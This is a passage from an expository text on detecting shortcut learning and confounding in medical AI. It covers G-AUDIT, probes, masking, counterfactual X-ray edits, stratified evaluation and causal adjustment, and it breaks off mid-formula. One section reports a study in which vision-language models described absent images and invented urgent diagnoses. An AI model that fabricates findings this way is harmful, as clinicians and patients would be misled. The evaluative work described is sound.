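Some explanations describe details that are not in the image. *Aggregate Accuracy Hides Diagnosis-Specific Failure in Medical Vision-Language Models* (2026) gives the example of an X-ray with a pneumothorax. HuatuoGPT-7B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B both reported no pneumothorax. HuatuoGPT-7B described well-expanded lungs and a centrally positioned mediastinum (the space between the lungs), and Qwen2.5-VL-7B described fully inflated lungs. Neither model identified any of the 432 pneumothoraces in the test. The anatomy in these explanations is specific and plausible, so a doctor would have to see many cases to discover that the model always answered no.

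A model may answer without using the image. *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image* (2026) found that three of nine models ignored the image, five used it for some findings and one behaved unstably. A model that received only the question was about as accurate as a radiologist, so high accuracy did not show that a model had used the X-ray.

Moll and colleagues found that even when an explanation acknowledged an inserted cue, the rest of it did not always match the image. They could score the explanations only because they had inserted the cues themselves. If a cue was already in the data, a developer first has to establish whether it changes the model's answer.

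## Testing whether a model relies on a suspected proxy

A proxy can mislead a model only if it is associated with the label, the model can detect it in the input, and the model's predictions depend on it. A scanner may leave a clear trace in every image, but if staff use it equally often for sick and healthy patients, recognising it does not help a network predict disease. Even if the scanner is associated with disease, the network may rely on the lungs instead. Developers can check the association and the detectability from the data alone, but they need to test the trained model to find out whether its predictions depend on the proxy.

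### Screening a dataset with G-AUDIT

*Detecting Dataset Bias in Medical AI* (Drenkow, Pavlak and colleagues, 2025) presents G-AUDIT, a procedure for checking the data. It requires the inputs, the labels and a list of recorded attributes, such as each patient's sex or each image's height in pixels, and gives each attribute two scores.

The first score, utility, measures how much the attribute reveals about the label. It is the mutual information between the attribute $A$ and the label $Y$:

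$$MI(A;Y) = H(Y) - H(Y \mid A)$$

$H(Y)$ is the uncertainty about the label, and $H(Y \mid A)$ is the average uncertainty that remains once the attribute is known. The researchers adjust the result for chance agreement and scale it so an attribute that always matches the label scores 1.

A feature with low utility can still have a sizeable association with the label. Suppose half of the photographs in a dataset show malignant skin lesions. Camera A took half of the photographs and camera B took the rest. If 63% of camera A's photographs show malignant lesions, compared with 37% of camera B's, the camera's utility is only about 0.05.

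The second score, detectability, measures how well a model can recover the attribute from the input:

1. Divide the dataset into several parts and set one aside.
2. Train a model on the other parts to predict the attribute from the input.
3. Use it to predict the attribute for the part set aside, and repeat until every patient has a prediction.
4. Calculate the mutual information between the predicted and actual attributes.

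In the example, a network could guess the camera more often than chance by detecting malignant lesions, even if the image held no trace of the camera. When the disease shapes the input, as in photographs of lesions, Drenkow and colleagues therefore train separate attribute models for malignant and benign cases. They don't do this when the inputs describe causes of the label, such as illnesses that lead to death, because separating patients by outcome could make unrelated causes look related, as with exercise and infection among the covid-19 app users.

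The researchers first applied G-AUDIT to ISIC 2019, a public collection of 25,331 training images of skin lesions:

| Attribute | Utility | Detectability |
|---|---|---|
| Year of collection | 0.052 | 0.862 |
| Image height | 0.050 | 0.887 |
| Image width | 0.048 | 0.865 |
| Age | 0.035 | 0.112 |
| Location on the body | 0.012 | 0.169 |
| Sex | 0.003 | 0.168 |
| Skin colour | 0.000 | 0.424 |

The three attributes at the top describe the image file, not the patient. Drenkow and colleagues suggest that they are proxies for the camera or the clinic. The researchers had resized all the images to the same dimensions, so the network must have recovered the original height and width from other traces. Skin colour was moderately detectable but had no association with malignancy in this dataset, so using it as a shortcut would not have helped a network predict malignancy.

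After the adjustment for chance, image width was far more detectable than sex, even though the model's F1 score, a common measure of classification accuracy, was 0.736 for sex and 0.510 for width. The unadjusted scores would have been misleading because sex has two categories, so guessing already gives a fairly high score, while width has many.

The second dataset contained 5,201 passages from medical records at Johns Hopkins. The task was to identify stigmatising language, such as a doctor's doubts about a patient's credibility. For two of the three types of language, clinical specialty had higher utility than the patient's race or sex. A model that relies on specialty could still treat groups unequally, because all the obstetrics patients were women and about 95% of the paediatric patients were Black.

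The third dataset covered 34,386 intensive care patients and 40 features for predicting death. The most detectable attributes included missing measurements, ventilator use and drugs that raise blood pressure. Detectability is a weaker clue in a table like this, because the features record many attributes directly. A missing temperature, for instance, appears as a negative placeholder value.

The researchers estimate the possible loss of AUC at a given utility by inserting an artificial marker that a network can easily detect, such as a watermark. They train networks on data in which the marker matches the label to varying degrees, then test them on data in which it always contradicts the label. When the marker's utility matched that of the top three skin-lesion attributes, the AUC fell by about 0.2. This is a worst case, since a new clinic would rarely reverse an association completely and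 real traces are harder to detect than a watermark.

An attribute can score high on both measures without being a harmful proxy. Patients on ventilators are usually very ill, for example, so it is reasonable for a model that forecasts deaths to use that fact. Drenkow and colleagues leave it to people who know the field to judge which attributes are harmful. Some of the evidence that the two scores predict what networks learn comes from *Data AUDIT* (2023), which presents an earlier version of the method for medical images. In experiments with hundreds of trained networks, it reliably identified nearly invisible artefacts that biased the models.

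### Why a successful probe does not prove use

Gichoya and colleagues showed in 2022 that networks could predict patients' self-reported race from chest X-rays with high accuracy. This raised the concern that diagnostic networks might use race. However, successfully training a network to predict race shows only that the images contain information about race.

A probe tests whether a diagnostic network's internal features contain information about a suspected proxy, such as race or scanner type. Researchers freeze the trained network, remove its last layer and train a new layer to predict the proxy from those features. If the new layer predicts the proxy accurately, the features contain that information, but the original last layer may not use it. Suppose a network has two internal features, one that measures cloudiness in the lungs and one that identifies the scanner, and its pneumonia score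 is twice the first feature. A probe can identify the scanner perfectly from the second feature, but changing that feature would not change the pneumonia score.

In the intensive care data, Drenkow and colleagues found that G-AUDIT's detectability scores agreed with the results of probing a network trained to predict death. The rank correlation was between 0.75 and 0.92, depending on the type of model used to calculate detectability. They caution that a successful probe does not even prove that the dataset is biased, because information about an attribute can be relevant to the task when the dataset is balanced.

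The ShortKit-ML toolkit combines probes with other methods of detecting an attribute in a network's features. Cajas and colleagues tested 12 methods on artificial features in which two groups of patients differed by a known amount. Three methods reported a shortcut every time, even when the groups did not differ. Four never reported one, because they needed information about training or predictions that the artificial data lacked.

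Requiring at least seven of the 12 methods to agree eliminated the false alarms. But three of those seven votes are automatic, so at least four of the five remaining methods must agree. When the groups differed by 0.2 standard deviations, only two of the five detected it, so the rule would miss a weak shortcut.

The same problem affects the results on real X-rays. In the MIMIC-CXR dataset, five of 13 methods found age and race in the features of every network tested. Excluding the three unreliable methods, as Cajas and colleagues recommend, leaves two of ten that did. Even full agreement between such methods would mainly show that the features contain the attribute, not how much the diagnosis depends on it.

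### Comparing the weights of two predictions

*Weight Space Correlation Analysis* (2025), a study by researchers in Denmark, addresses this gap by comparing the original last layer with the probe. Each layer multiplies the network's internal features by a set of weights and adds up the results. If $w$ contains the weights for the diagnosis and $v$ the weights for the scanner, their cosine similarity is

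$$\cos(w,v) = \frac{w \cdot v}{\lVert w \rVert \, \lVert v \rVert}$$

A similarity near 1 means the two predictions combine the features in similar proportions. In a network with two features, the weights (3, 4) and (0, 1) have a similarity of 0.8, while (1, 0) and (0, 1) have a similarity of 0. Before the comparison, the researchers discard combinations of features that hardly vary between images.

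They tried the method on ultrasound images of fetuses, using a network that recognised whether an image showed the head, abdomen, femur or thorax. A probe identified the scanner with an AUC of 0.914, but its weights had little similarity to the weights for the body parts. They then created a biased training set in which most images of each body part came from a single scanner, for example 700 of 1,000 head images. The similarity rose in networks trained on this set, especially one also trained to identify the scanner, but stayed close to zero with a balanced set. Accuracy hardly differed between the datasets, so an ordinary test would not have revealed the bias.

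Similarity can be high even if the network never uses the scanner, because a probe can guess the scanner in the biased set by recognising the body part, and this could align the two sets of weights. The researchers acknowledge that the method does not show which prediction depends on which. Training a separate scanner probe for each body part, as G-AUDIT does with labels, would help to distinguish a network that uses the scanner from a probe that only recognises the body part.

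Low similarity does not rule out shortcut learning as the reason for a model's failure on a new scanner, although the study claims that it does. Consider another network with two internal features, measured in standard deviations. Switching from scanner A to scanner B raises the first feature by 1 and the second by 3, and among images from the same scanner the two features have a correlation of one third. Once the second feature is known, the first adds nothing to a prediction of the scanner, so the best linear probe puts all its weight on the second. If the diagnosis uses only the first feature, the similarity is exactly 0. Yet switching to scanner B raises the diagnostic score by the weight on that feature. If the weight is 1, the switch multiplies the predicted odds of disease by 2.7.

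The researchers also examined SA-SonoNet, a network that predicts premature birth from ultrasound images of the cervix:

| Attribute | AUC of the probe | Similarity to the birth prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Pixel spacing | 0.95 | Moderate |
| Cervical length | 0.80 | Moderate |
| Scanner | 0.77 | Weak |
| Birth weight | 0.61 | Strong |

A short cervix is an established sign of risk, so its similarity is reassuring. The researchers disregard the result for birth weight because the probe could barely predict it. They conclude that the network relies on clinical signs and not on how staff acquired the images. But pixel spacing, the physical distance that each pixel represents, is also a property of image acquisition. The network receives it as an input to help estimate size. That use could be legitimate, but the spacing could also be a proxy for a clinic or machine.

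### Varying how strongly the network encodes the proxy

In *Detecting shortcut learning for fair medical AI using shortcut testing*, Brown and colleagues (2023) train a series of networks that encode an attribute, such as the patient's age, to different degrees. Each network has one output for the disease and another for the attribute. During training, the developers can reward or penalise information about age in the features that the two outputs share. If the gap in performance between younger and older patients grows as the encoding gets stronger, the network probably uses age as a shortcut. If the gap stays the same, it probably has another cause.

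This method avoids the main weakness of a single probe because it tests whether performance changes with the amount of encoded information. But it requires retraining the network many times, which a hospital that has bought a finished product cannot do. The conclusion also applies more to the training procedure than to any one model, and changing the encoding could alter other features at the same time.

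In a similar comparison from the fetal ultrasound experiment, the researchers trained the network to identify the scanner as well as the body part. The AUC for the scanner rose from 0.914 to 0.997, but accuracy for the body part on images from the same source barely changed, from 95.8% to 95.7%. To test for a harmful shortcut, the researchers would also need images in which the usual link between scanner and body part was absent or reversed.

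### Covering the region that matters

Masking requires knowing less about the suspected proxy. Researchers cover the part of an image where the disease should be visible and check whether a network can still predict the label.

In *Mask of Truth*, Sourget, Hestbek-Møller and colleagues (2025) used 93,203 chest X-rays from PadChest, a Spanish dataset. They trained networks on full images, on images with only the lungs visible and on images with the lungs covered. For both kinds of masked image, the mask followed either the exact outline of the lungs or a rectangle around them. They then tested every network on every version.

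Training and testing a model on images with the lungs covered shows whether clues exist outside the lungs. With the whole rectangle around the lungs covered, the lowest AUC among the five conditions was 0.74, for pneumonia. A simple model based on birth year, sex and the direction of the X-ray beam reached only 0.60 for pneumonia. The covered images therefore contained more information about pneumonia than those three facts.

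Testing networks trained on full images shows whether they use such clues. For all five conditions, the networks did better on images without lungs than on images with only the lungs. With just the exact outline of the lungs visible, the AUC was close to or below 0.5 for three conditions, including pneumonia.

Some clues outside the lungs are medically valid. An enlarged heart lies mostly outside the lung masks, and a pleural effusion can collect next to them. Reliance on areas outside the lungs is harder to explain this way for pneumonia. The networks may also have failed on the lung-only images partly because their training images didn't show lungs surrounded by black. Their performance returned almost to normal when the researchers enlarged the visible area. This result fits both that explanation and reliance on clues near the lungs.

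Sourget and colleagues repeated the test on 1,345 photographs of the retina from the Chákṣu dataset. Doctors diagnose glaucoma from the optic disc, where the optic nerve leaves the eye. These are the AUCs for networks trained and tested on the same kind of image:

| Visible part of the image | AUC for glaucoma |
|---|---|
| Everything | 0.68 |
| Only the disc, exact outline | 0.78 |
| Only a rectangle around the disc | 0.64 |
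| Everything except the disc | 0.58 |
| Everything except the rectangle | 0.44 |

This looks much more like a network that relies on the right region, although the outline of a mask can also reveal the label. When the researchers slightly enlarged the masks for only one of the two classes, the AUC of the disc-only network rose to 1.0. The network was apparently sensitive to disc size, which is not a sign of glaucoma by itself. Part of its advantage with exact outlines could therefore come from the shape and size of the masks. Rectangular masks hide the exact shape but can still reveal size.

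### Adding one finding to an X-ray

A more selective test changes one feature and leaves the rest of the image alone. DeGrave and colleagues did this by hand when they swapped markers between X-rays. Image generators can also change the anatomy.

In *RoentMod*, Cooke, Jung and colleagues (2025) built a tool that adds a finding to a real chest X-ray from a written instruction, such as "right upper lobe mass". They used it to test whether models confuse one disease with another. For example, adding a lung mass should not raise the predicted risk of a hernia, but it might if the model has learned to treat any sign of illness as evidence of every other illness.

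A radiologist and a radiology resident each checked 400 edited images. They judged 93% of them realistic. For six of the eight findings, the requested change appeared in 89% to 99% of the images. The researchers dropped the other two findings, emphysema and lung nodules, because those changes appeared less reliably.

Cooke and colleagues then added one finding to X-rays with no reported disease and gave the original and edited versions to four existing models. In all four, the addition changed the predictions for other conditions. In Ark+, a large pretrained model, adding a lung mass raised the other predictions by 20 to 58 percentile points. In another, ElixrB, predictions of pneumonia and fluid in the lungs rose by 58 to 75 points after unrelated additions. Percentiles can make a small change look large, though. If a model gives nearly everyone a hernia risk between 0.1% and 0.3%, a tiny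 increase can move a patient past most of the others.

The edits also added findings that nobody had requested. An enlarged heart appeared in 35% to 50% of images for most of the other findings, so a model that predicted one for those images was right. This does not explain the increases for conditions that the readers seldom saw. Still, the image generator had learned from real hospital X-rays, so it may have added subtle features that usually accompany a disease. Cooke and colleagues acknowledge that the edits may contain changes that people cannot see.

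The researchers next trained a new model on real X-rays from the National Institutes of Health (NIH) and edited versions of them. On the NIH and MIMIC-CXR datasets, its AUC was 3% to 19% higher than that of a model trained only on the real images. On external datasets, it was 1% to 11% higher for five of the six conditions. Most of the unwanted changes in predictions disappeared.

The retraining introduced a new error in the opposite direction. Each edited image had only one added finding, so the model learned to underestimate other conditions when one was present. In a patient with both pneumonia and heart failure, it could underestimate one of them. Cooke and colleagues suggest adding several findings to the same image. Models trained on much larger collections still performed better than the retrained model on outside data.

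### Withholding the image

For a model that answers questions about images, the simplest intervention is to leave out the image. Live Science's *AI 'mirages' mean tools used to analyze medical scans could fabricate their findings* describes a March 2026 preprint in which researchers did this with 12 models. They asked questions such as which tissue a microscope slide showed, with or without attaching the slide. The questions covered 20 fields, from medical scans to satellite photographs.

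When asked about a missing image, the models sometimes pointed out that it was missing, but most of the time they described an image that did not exist and answered the question. The researchers call this a mirage. It occurred in all 12 models and all 20 fields, but was particularly pronounced in medicine, where the invented findings tended towards diagnoses that need urgent follow-up. The models also did well on standard benchmarks without the images.

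A model that scores well without images can answer the benchmark from the wording of the questions and what it learned in training, but it may still use an image when it receives one. Suppose a model answers 70 of 100 questions correctly without the images and 75 with them. The total rises by only five, but the images may have changed many more answers, some for the better and some for the worse. A tester could replace each image with another patient's and count how many answers change. If almost none do, the model is not using the images much.

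The test is useful even if the model normally relies on images. Mohammad Asadi, the preprint's first author, told Live Science that a model may not warn the user when some of the uploaded images are corrupt or missing. Before using the model, a hospital can check for this by omitting a few images.

### Comparing patients who share the proxy

A tester who has only a model's scores, the true labels and a record of the suspected proxy can use stratified evaluation, which means dividing the patients by the proxy and calculating the AUC within each group.

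Suppose 1,000 patients have chest X-rays from either a portable or a fixed scanner:

| Scanner | With pneumonia | Without pneumonia | AUC within the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Portable | 180 | 80 | 0.5 |
| Fixed | 20 | 720 | 0.5 |
| **All patients** | 200 | 800 | **0.90** |

The model scores every portable image higher than every fixed one and orders images from the same type of scanner at random. Suppose a tester pairs each patient who has pneumonia with each patient who doesn't. In 81% of the pairs, only the patient with pneumonia has a portable image, so the model ranks the pair correctly. In 1%, only the patient without pneumonia has one, so the model ranks the pair incorrectly. In the remaining 18%, both images come from the same type of scanner, and the model is right half of the time. The AUC is therefore 0.81 + 0.09 = 0.90, although the model cannot recognise pneumonia.

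Matched evaluation pairs each patient who has the disease with a similar patient who does not. In this example, a tester could form 80 pairs from the portable images and 20 from the fixed ones, and the AUC would again be 0.5. Matching can handle several suspected proxies at once, as when Badgeley and colleagues matched hip X-rays on both patient and hospital variables. But matching shrinks the test set. Here, half of the patients with pneumonia have no partner.

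Both methods can miss a proxy that a model uses alongside real signs of disease. A second model might rank patients perfectly within each scanner group but score every portable image higher than every fixed one. Its AUC would be 1.0 in both groups and 0.99 overall. A tester can find the problem by comparing the scores of patients without pneumonia between the two scanners. If the scores are much higher on the portable scanner, either the model relies on the scanner or those patients look sicker in other ways.

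A lower AUC within groups can also be a false alarm if the grouping variable is useful evidence, as tumour grade may be in the biomarker tests of Dawood and colleagues. The result counts most strongly against the model when the AUC falls to 0.5, because the model then adds nothing to the grouping variables.

Small groups make even that result uncertain. With 20 patients who have pneumonia and 720 who do not, a model that guesses would usually get an AUC between 0.37 and 0.63. Published studies often have too few patients for such comparisons. ICT&health's *Bias bij medische AI blijft vaak buiten beeld* describes a review of 545 validation studies of commercial radiology products. Only 77 (14%) reported both the size of each demographic group and how well the product worked in it. For products that detect tuberculosis, 67% of the datasets were at risk of having too few patients to assess men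 and women separately. The review looked at sex, age, and race or ethnicity, so it does not show how often developers check scanners or hospitals.

### Proxies that nobody suspects

Most of these tests require the tester to name the proxy in advance. G-AUDIT, probes and stratified evaluation can use only recorded attributes, and RoentMod needs a finding that a person can describe in words. If no field records a quirk such as the inverted colours of Mount Sinai's emergency X-rays, a search of the recorded attributes could find it only through a related one, such as the department.

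Masking avoids this requirement, but testers must agree on where the disease should be visible. Withholding the image has neither requirement, but it works only for models that also receive text. When either test reveals a problem, testers still have to find out which clue the model used.

*Shortcut learning in medical AI hinders generalization* (2024) instead estimates the combined effect of such clues. The study covered 207,487 patients in 13 datasets, including X-rays, heart recordings and discharge summaries. Conventional testing overestimated accuracy on external data by 20% on average, which the researchers attribute to differences in how staff collected the data. For example, doctors who suspect a lung disease may order a special scan to confirm it, so the type of scan reveals their suspicion. The method predicted accuracy on external data to within 4% on average, using only the original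 datasets. A developer can therefore be warned before using a model at a second hospital, but an estimate of lost accuracy does not identify the proxy responsible.

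## Adding the missing variable

Most reliance tests need a record of the suspected proxy. In the asthma case, the model's inputs already included the proxy but not the care that patients received. A developer who can obtain such a missing variable can add it, refit the model and check whether the suspicious pattern changes.

### From a suspicious curve to a hypothesis

Caruana and colleagues warned in 2015 that risk curves can change when a developer adds or removes correlated inputs, so refitting the model with the missing variable is a useful test. If asthma lowers the predicted risk only because asthmatics received intensive care, the asthma term should rise once the model includes intensive care as an input.

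The curve does not reveal which variable to add. Someone who knows how the hospital works has to propose one, and several may fit the same pattern:

| Pattern | Possible missing variable | Input to add |
|---|---|---|
| Asthma lowers the risk of death from pneumonia | Intensity of care | Intensive care within hours of arrival |
| Asthma lowers the risk of death from pneumonia | Time to treatment | Hours from first symptoms to first antibiotic |
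| Asthma lowers the risk of death from pneumonia | Severity | Vital signs on arrival, before any treatment |
| Pneumonia risk jumps at age 67 | Retirement or a change of insurer | Employment and type of insurance |
| Predicted pneumonia risk is higher on portable X-rays | Site | Hospital and ward |

All three explanations of the asthma pattern predict that the asthma term will rise when the missing input is added, so a developer should add the inputs one at a time as well as together. Site needs extra care because a separate term for each hospital can account for differences between the training hospitals, but a new hospital has no term. Recording what differs between the hospitals, such as their admission rules, gives the model inputs it can also use at a new hospital.

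A test of how added variables affect a model should change only the inputs. In the pneumonia model of Caruana and colleagues, which has 46 inputs, the age term ranges from −0.27 to about +0.35. In their readmission model, which has 3,956 inputs, age adds at most 0.03. They suggest that thousands of more specific inputs leave less for age to explain. But the two models also predict different outcomes in different patients, so comparing them cannot show how much the extra inputs mattered.

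### The asthma table with level of care included

In the invented asthma hospital, doctors gave intensive care to 90% of asthmatics and 10% of other patients. Comparing patients at the same level of care reverses the association:

| Patients compared | Deaths, asthma | Deaths, no asthma | Odds ratio for asthma |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 7.4% | 11.2% | 0.63 |
| With intensive care | 6% | 4% | 1.5 |
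| Without intensive care | 20% | 12% | 1.8 |

A logistic model with both asthma and level of care as inputs combines the last two rows into a single odds ratio of about 1.65, so the weight on asthma moves from −0.46 to +0.50. A pair term for the two inputs would let the model keep the two odds ratios separate.

The omitted-variable formula from the first section explains the reversal. In a linear model with both inputs, asthma raises the risk of death by 3.1 percentage points, and intensive care lowers it by 8.6. The share of patients in intensive care is 80 points higher among asthmatics, so when level of care is left out, the fitted effect of asthma is 3.1 + (−8.6 × 0.8) = −3.8 points. This matches the difference between the death rates of asthmatics (7.4%) and other patients (11.2%).

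### What a changed or unchanged curve means

The new weight shows that some of the lower risk the model attributed to asthma should have been attributed to level of care or something correlated with it. It does not prove that intensive care saved the asthmatics, because the result would be the same if intensive care had no effect and doctors had reserved it for patients who were going to survive anyway.

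A curve can also move for reasons unrelated to confounding. Logistic coefficients change when a model gains any strong predictor, and a model can split an effect almost arbitrarily between correlated terms. A developer can refit both models on resampled patients to see how much movement to expect by chance. The developer can also compare the result with a model given a shuffled copy of the intensive care record, which contains no information about individual patients.

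If the asthma term stays negative, the hypothesis may be wrong or the new input may be inaccurate. Suppose the invented hospital records the wrong level of care for 20% of patients, at random. The odds ratio for asthma is then 0.65 among patients whose record shows intensive care and 0.86 among the others. Asthma still looks protective in both groups, although differences in care explain the whole pattern.

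Even a perfect record of care can leave the asthma term negative if doctors choose patients for intensive care by severity. Suppose they send every asthmatic there, but other patients only if their pneumonia is severe. Among intensive care patients with severe pneumonia, 30% of asthmatics and 24% of other patients die. Among asthmatics with mild pneumonia, 4% die. If a fifth of the asthmatics have severe pneumonia, 9.2% of asthmatics in intensive care die, compared with 24% of the other patients. Asthma looks protective among patients with identical care because most of the asthmatics have mild pneumonia. The developer would have to add severity to the model too.

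### Sicker patients receive more treatment

Severity also distorts the effect of the treatment itself. In another invented group of 2,000 patients, intensive care halves everyone's risk, and doctors give it mainly to severe cases:

| Patients | Deaths with intensive care | Deaths without it |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 severe cases | 160 of 800 (20%) | 80 of 200 (40%) |
| 1,000 mild cases | 5 of 100 (5%) | 90 of 900 (10%) |
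| All | 165 of 900 (18.3%) | 170 of 1,100 (15.5%) |

If a model includes level of care but not severity, level of care becomes a proxy for severity, and the model predicts a higher risk with intensive care than without it. The New Zealand cardiovascular model in the first section had the same problem with blood-pressure medication.

In *The risks of risk assessment*, van Geloven and colleagues explain when a model with treatment as an input can predict what would happen if doctors changed the treatment. The other inputs must form a "valid adjustment set", meaning they account for whatever influenced both treatment and outcome and include no consequences of the treatment. The way patients entered the data must also not create a false association. Developers normally choose inputs to improve accuracy, so a model is unlikely to meet these conditions by accident.

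### When doctors treated every such patient

Now suppose that doctors in the asthma hospital had sent all 1,000 asthmatics to intensive care and 60 had died. The records would then contain no asthmatics who went without intensive care, so they would give no information about what happens to such patients.

An additive model still predicts a risk of death for asthmatics who do not receive intensive care. Among patients in intensive care, asthma multiplies the odds of death by 1.53. The model applies the same factor to the 12% risk of patients without asthma who do not receive intensive care, and predicts 17.3%. This prediction depends entirely on the assumption that asthma has the same odds ratio at both levels of care. A true risk of 12% or 50% would fit the records equally well. Adding more inputs, or a million more patients whom doctors treated in the same way, would not test the assumption.

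Statisticians call the missing condition positivity, or overlap. For every combination of patient characteristics, the data must include both treated and untreated patients, or enough similar patients for a model to estimate the missing group's outcomes. Van Geloven, Swanson and colleagues note in *Prediction meets causal inference* (2020) that if doctors treat all patients of some kind within a year, the data cannot show those patients' untreated risk beyond one year. A developer may then have to predict over a shorter period.

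Thin overlap also makes the risk estimate imprecise. With 20 deaths among 100 untreated asthmatics, as in the original table, a 95% confidence interval for the risk runs from about 13% to 29%. With two deaths among ten, it runs from about 6% to 51%.

This limits what refitting could have achieved with the 1987–88 pneumonia data. All of those patients were in hospital, so a record of who received intensive care would have allowed a comparison with ordinary wards, but not the comparison with home care needed to decide whom to send home. Van Geloven and colleagues describe a similar problem with EuroSCORE, a model of death after heart surgery. Some people suggested using it to decide whether to operate, although every patient in the development data had surgery.

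### Inputs recorded after the decision

A record of intensive care also needs a time stamp. If the input covers the entire hospital stay, it includes intensive care for patients who collapsed on an ordinary ward on the third day, so the model learns about their deterioration from an entry that did not exist at triage. Restricting the input to the first few hours removes most of this leak.

Time to treatment can also introduce what epidemiologists call immortal time bias, because patients must live long enough to receive the treatment. Suppose 100 of 1,000 patients die on the first day. The other 900 receive a drug on the second day, and 90 of them die later. Even if the drug does nothing, 10% of the treated patients died, compared with all of the untreated ones.

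A higher AUC does not prove that the developer has added the right variable. In the original asthma table, adding level of care raises the AUC from 0.52 to 0.56, but adding an input that leaks the outcome could raise it much further.

### Predicting risk under a stated treatment

At triage, the doctor cannot enter the patient's level of care because she has not decided it yet. She needs a prediction for each option, such as the 6% for asthmatics with intensive care and the 20% for those without it.

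Treatments that may start later raise more questions. Van Geloven, Swanson and colleagues illustrated them with 2,045 Dutch patients who were starting dialysis, 749 of whom later received a kidney transplant. The researchers used a deliberately simple model with only age and type of dialysis as inputs. These are its ten-year predictions for a 50-year-old on haemodialysis, which filters the blood through a machine:

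| Question | Prediction |
|---|---|
| How likely is death if nobody receives a transplant? | 59–62% |
| How likely is death if transplants continue as in the past? | 43% |
| How likely is death before a transplant? | 34% |
| How likely is either death or a transplant? | 95% |

Only the first row can inform a decision about whether to transplant. The other three depend on hospitals continuing to allocate kidneys as they did in the data. A hospital planning its dialysis capacity might use the last row, which implies that only 5% of such patients will be alive without a transplant after ten years.

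The range in the first row comes from four estimation methods, two of which adjusted for changes in other illnesses, body mass index and blood calcium during follow-up. Their close agreement is only mildly reassuring, because all four assume that nothing missing from the records affected both who was chosen for a transplant and survival. If doctors chose patients who were fitter in ways the records don't show, all four methods would overestimate the risk without transplants.

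Published models often come without a statement of the question they are meant to answer. In a review that the study cites, five of 16 models of death on dialysis had no reported method for handling transplants. In another five, follow-up ended at transplant, with no explanation of how this affected the meaning of the predicted risk.

### Marginal structural models

Adding a variable to the inputs does not work if doctors will only learn its value later. Suppose a model is meant to help doctors decide whether to prescribe statins now. Some patients in the training data started statins years after the prediction, often because their cholesterol had risen. If the developer keeps only patients who never started statins, the remaining patients will be unusually healthy. If the developer adds later cholesterol readings as inputs, they will hide part of the benefit of statins, because statins lower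 cholesterol. Doctors also won't have those readings when they make the decision.

A marginal structural model uses the later readings to weight the training patients, so the finished model doesn't need them as inputs. Sperrin, Martin and colleagues (2017), in *Using marginal structural models to adjust for treatment drop-in*, brought the method into clinical prediction. For each patient, they calculate

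$$w = \prod_k \frac{P(A_k = a_k \mid \text{earlier treatment}, X_0)}{P(A_k = a_k \mid \text{earlier treatment}, X_0, \dots, X_k)}$$

Here $A_k$ is treatment at time $k$, $a_k$ is what the patient received, $X_0$ contains the inputs available at the time of prediction, and $X_k$ contains measurements at time $k$. Patients get a large weight if their treatment was unusual given their later measurements. The developer fits a weighted model to the initial inputs and treatments, then sets every treatment to "no" to predict untreated risk.

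The table of severe and mild cases shows why weighting works. Only 200 of the 1,000 severe cases went without intensive care, so each of them gets a weight of 5 and together they represent all 1,000 (this simple version puts 1 in the numerator). Each of the 900 untreated mild cases gets a weight of 1.11. The weighted risk is 25% without intensive care and 12.5% with it, so the benefit of intensive care reappears even though severity is not an input to the final model. If doctors had treated every severe case, there would be no untreated ones to weight, which is the overlap problem again.

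Sperrin and colleagues tested the method on simulated patients with one risk factor and a treatment that they could receive at two times. In one scenario, half of the patients received treatment at each time, and higher-risk patients were more likely to get it. The researchers then calculated how many patients would start treatment if doctors treated anyone with a predicted untreated risk above 40%:

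| Model | Patients above the threshold |
|---|---|
| Ignores treatment | 2.9% |
| Fitted only to patients untreated at the start | 14.9% |
| Includes treatment at the start as an input | 15.1% |
| Marginal structural model | 29.2% |

Only the marginal structural model was well calibrated when nobody received treatment. The model that ignored treatment would have left about 90% of the eligible patients untreated, and the other two almost half. All four models ranked untreated patients by the same risk factor, so the error could not show up in AUC.

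The simulation favours the method because the researchers generated the data without any unrecorded confounder. They acknowledge that hidden confounding is a serious threat in routine records. The simulation also left out that hospitals measure sicker patients more often and at irregular times.

Such predictions are harder to check on real patients than an ordinary model's, because nobody observes what would have happened to a treated patient without treatment. Van Geloven and colleagues therefore call for causal methods in validation as well as development. Van Amsterdam and colleagues suggest cluster randomised trials, which assign whole groups, such as hospitals, to use a model or not, and measure whether it improves patients' outcomes.

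### Adding findings from notes to a respiratory-distress model

Sometimes the missing variable is in the hospital's records, but only as free text. Acute respiratory distress syndrome (ARDS) is a severe form of lung failure that hospitals often fail to record as a diagnosis. Heart failure can also cause low blood oxygen, so a model that receives only measurements may confuse it with ARDS.

In *Improving ARDS Diagnosis Through Context-Aware Concept Bottleneck Models*, Narain, Majumdar and colleagues (2025) studied 1,953 intensive care patients with respiratory failure, 1,030 of whom had ARDS according to an expert clinician. A concept bottleneck model first predicts readable intermediate findings, called concepts, then predicts the label from them. The original model had 14 concepts based on organ-failure scores and earlier lung disease. The researchers asked a large language model eight yes-or-no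 questions about each patient's notes, including whether the patient had pneumonia, heart failure or cloudiness in both lungs, and added the answers as concepts.

Missed cases of ARDS fell from 77 to 22, while false alarms rose from 46 to 55. The original model wrongly predicted ARDS in one patient with influenza and chronic lung disease because of the patient's organ-failure scores. The patient's notes mentioned heart failure, and the new model corrected the error. In a separate set of 50 patients, the new model found about 20 of the 21 ARDS cases, compared with 12 for the original.

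Heart failure is the kind of missing variable a doctor would suggest, but one of the eight questions asked for an overall impression of whether the patient had ARDS. The language model answered it from the discharge summary, which often contains the final diagnosis. In one case the language model answered "yes" for a patient who did not have ARDS, and the new model wrongly predicted ARDS. Changing that answer to "no" corrected the prediction, so the new model relied on it. Refitting the model without this question would show how much of the improvement came from the other seven.

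Narain and colleagues argue that the notes are less prone to leakage because they were written independently of the labelling. However, the clinician who assigned the labels read notes, X-ray reports and heart scans from the same records. The researchers also cite a near tripling of the mutual information between the predicted and true labels as a sign of less leakage, but a concept that reveals the diagnosis would also increase it. Their additional leakage measures cover only the 14 original concepts.

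This matters less for the study's stated purpose of finding past ARDS cases in a database, but a doctor treating a patient on the second day does not have a discharge summary. The researchers plan to train future models on records from a limited period.

### Ranking measured variables with ConfoundingSHAP

A developer with dozens of recorded variables may want to know which ones matter most for separating a treatment's effect from the choice of who receives it. Correlated variables share information, so the answer can depend on the order in which the developer adds them. *ConfoundingSHAP* (Brockschmidt, Thies and colleagues, 2026) addresses this with the Shapley formula, which averages each variable's contribution over all orders.

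For any set of variables $S$, the method calculates

$$b_S = \delta_S - \tau_S$$

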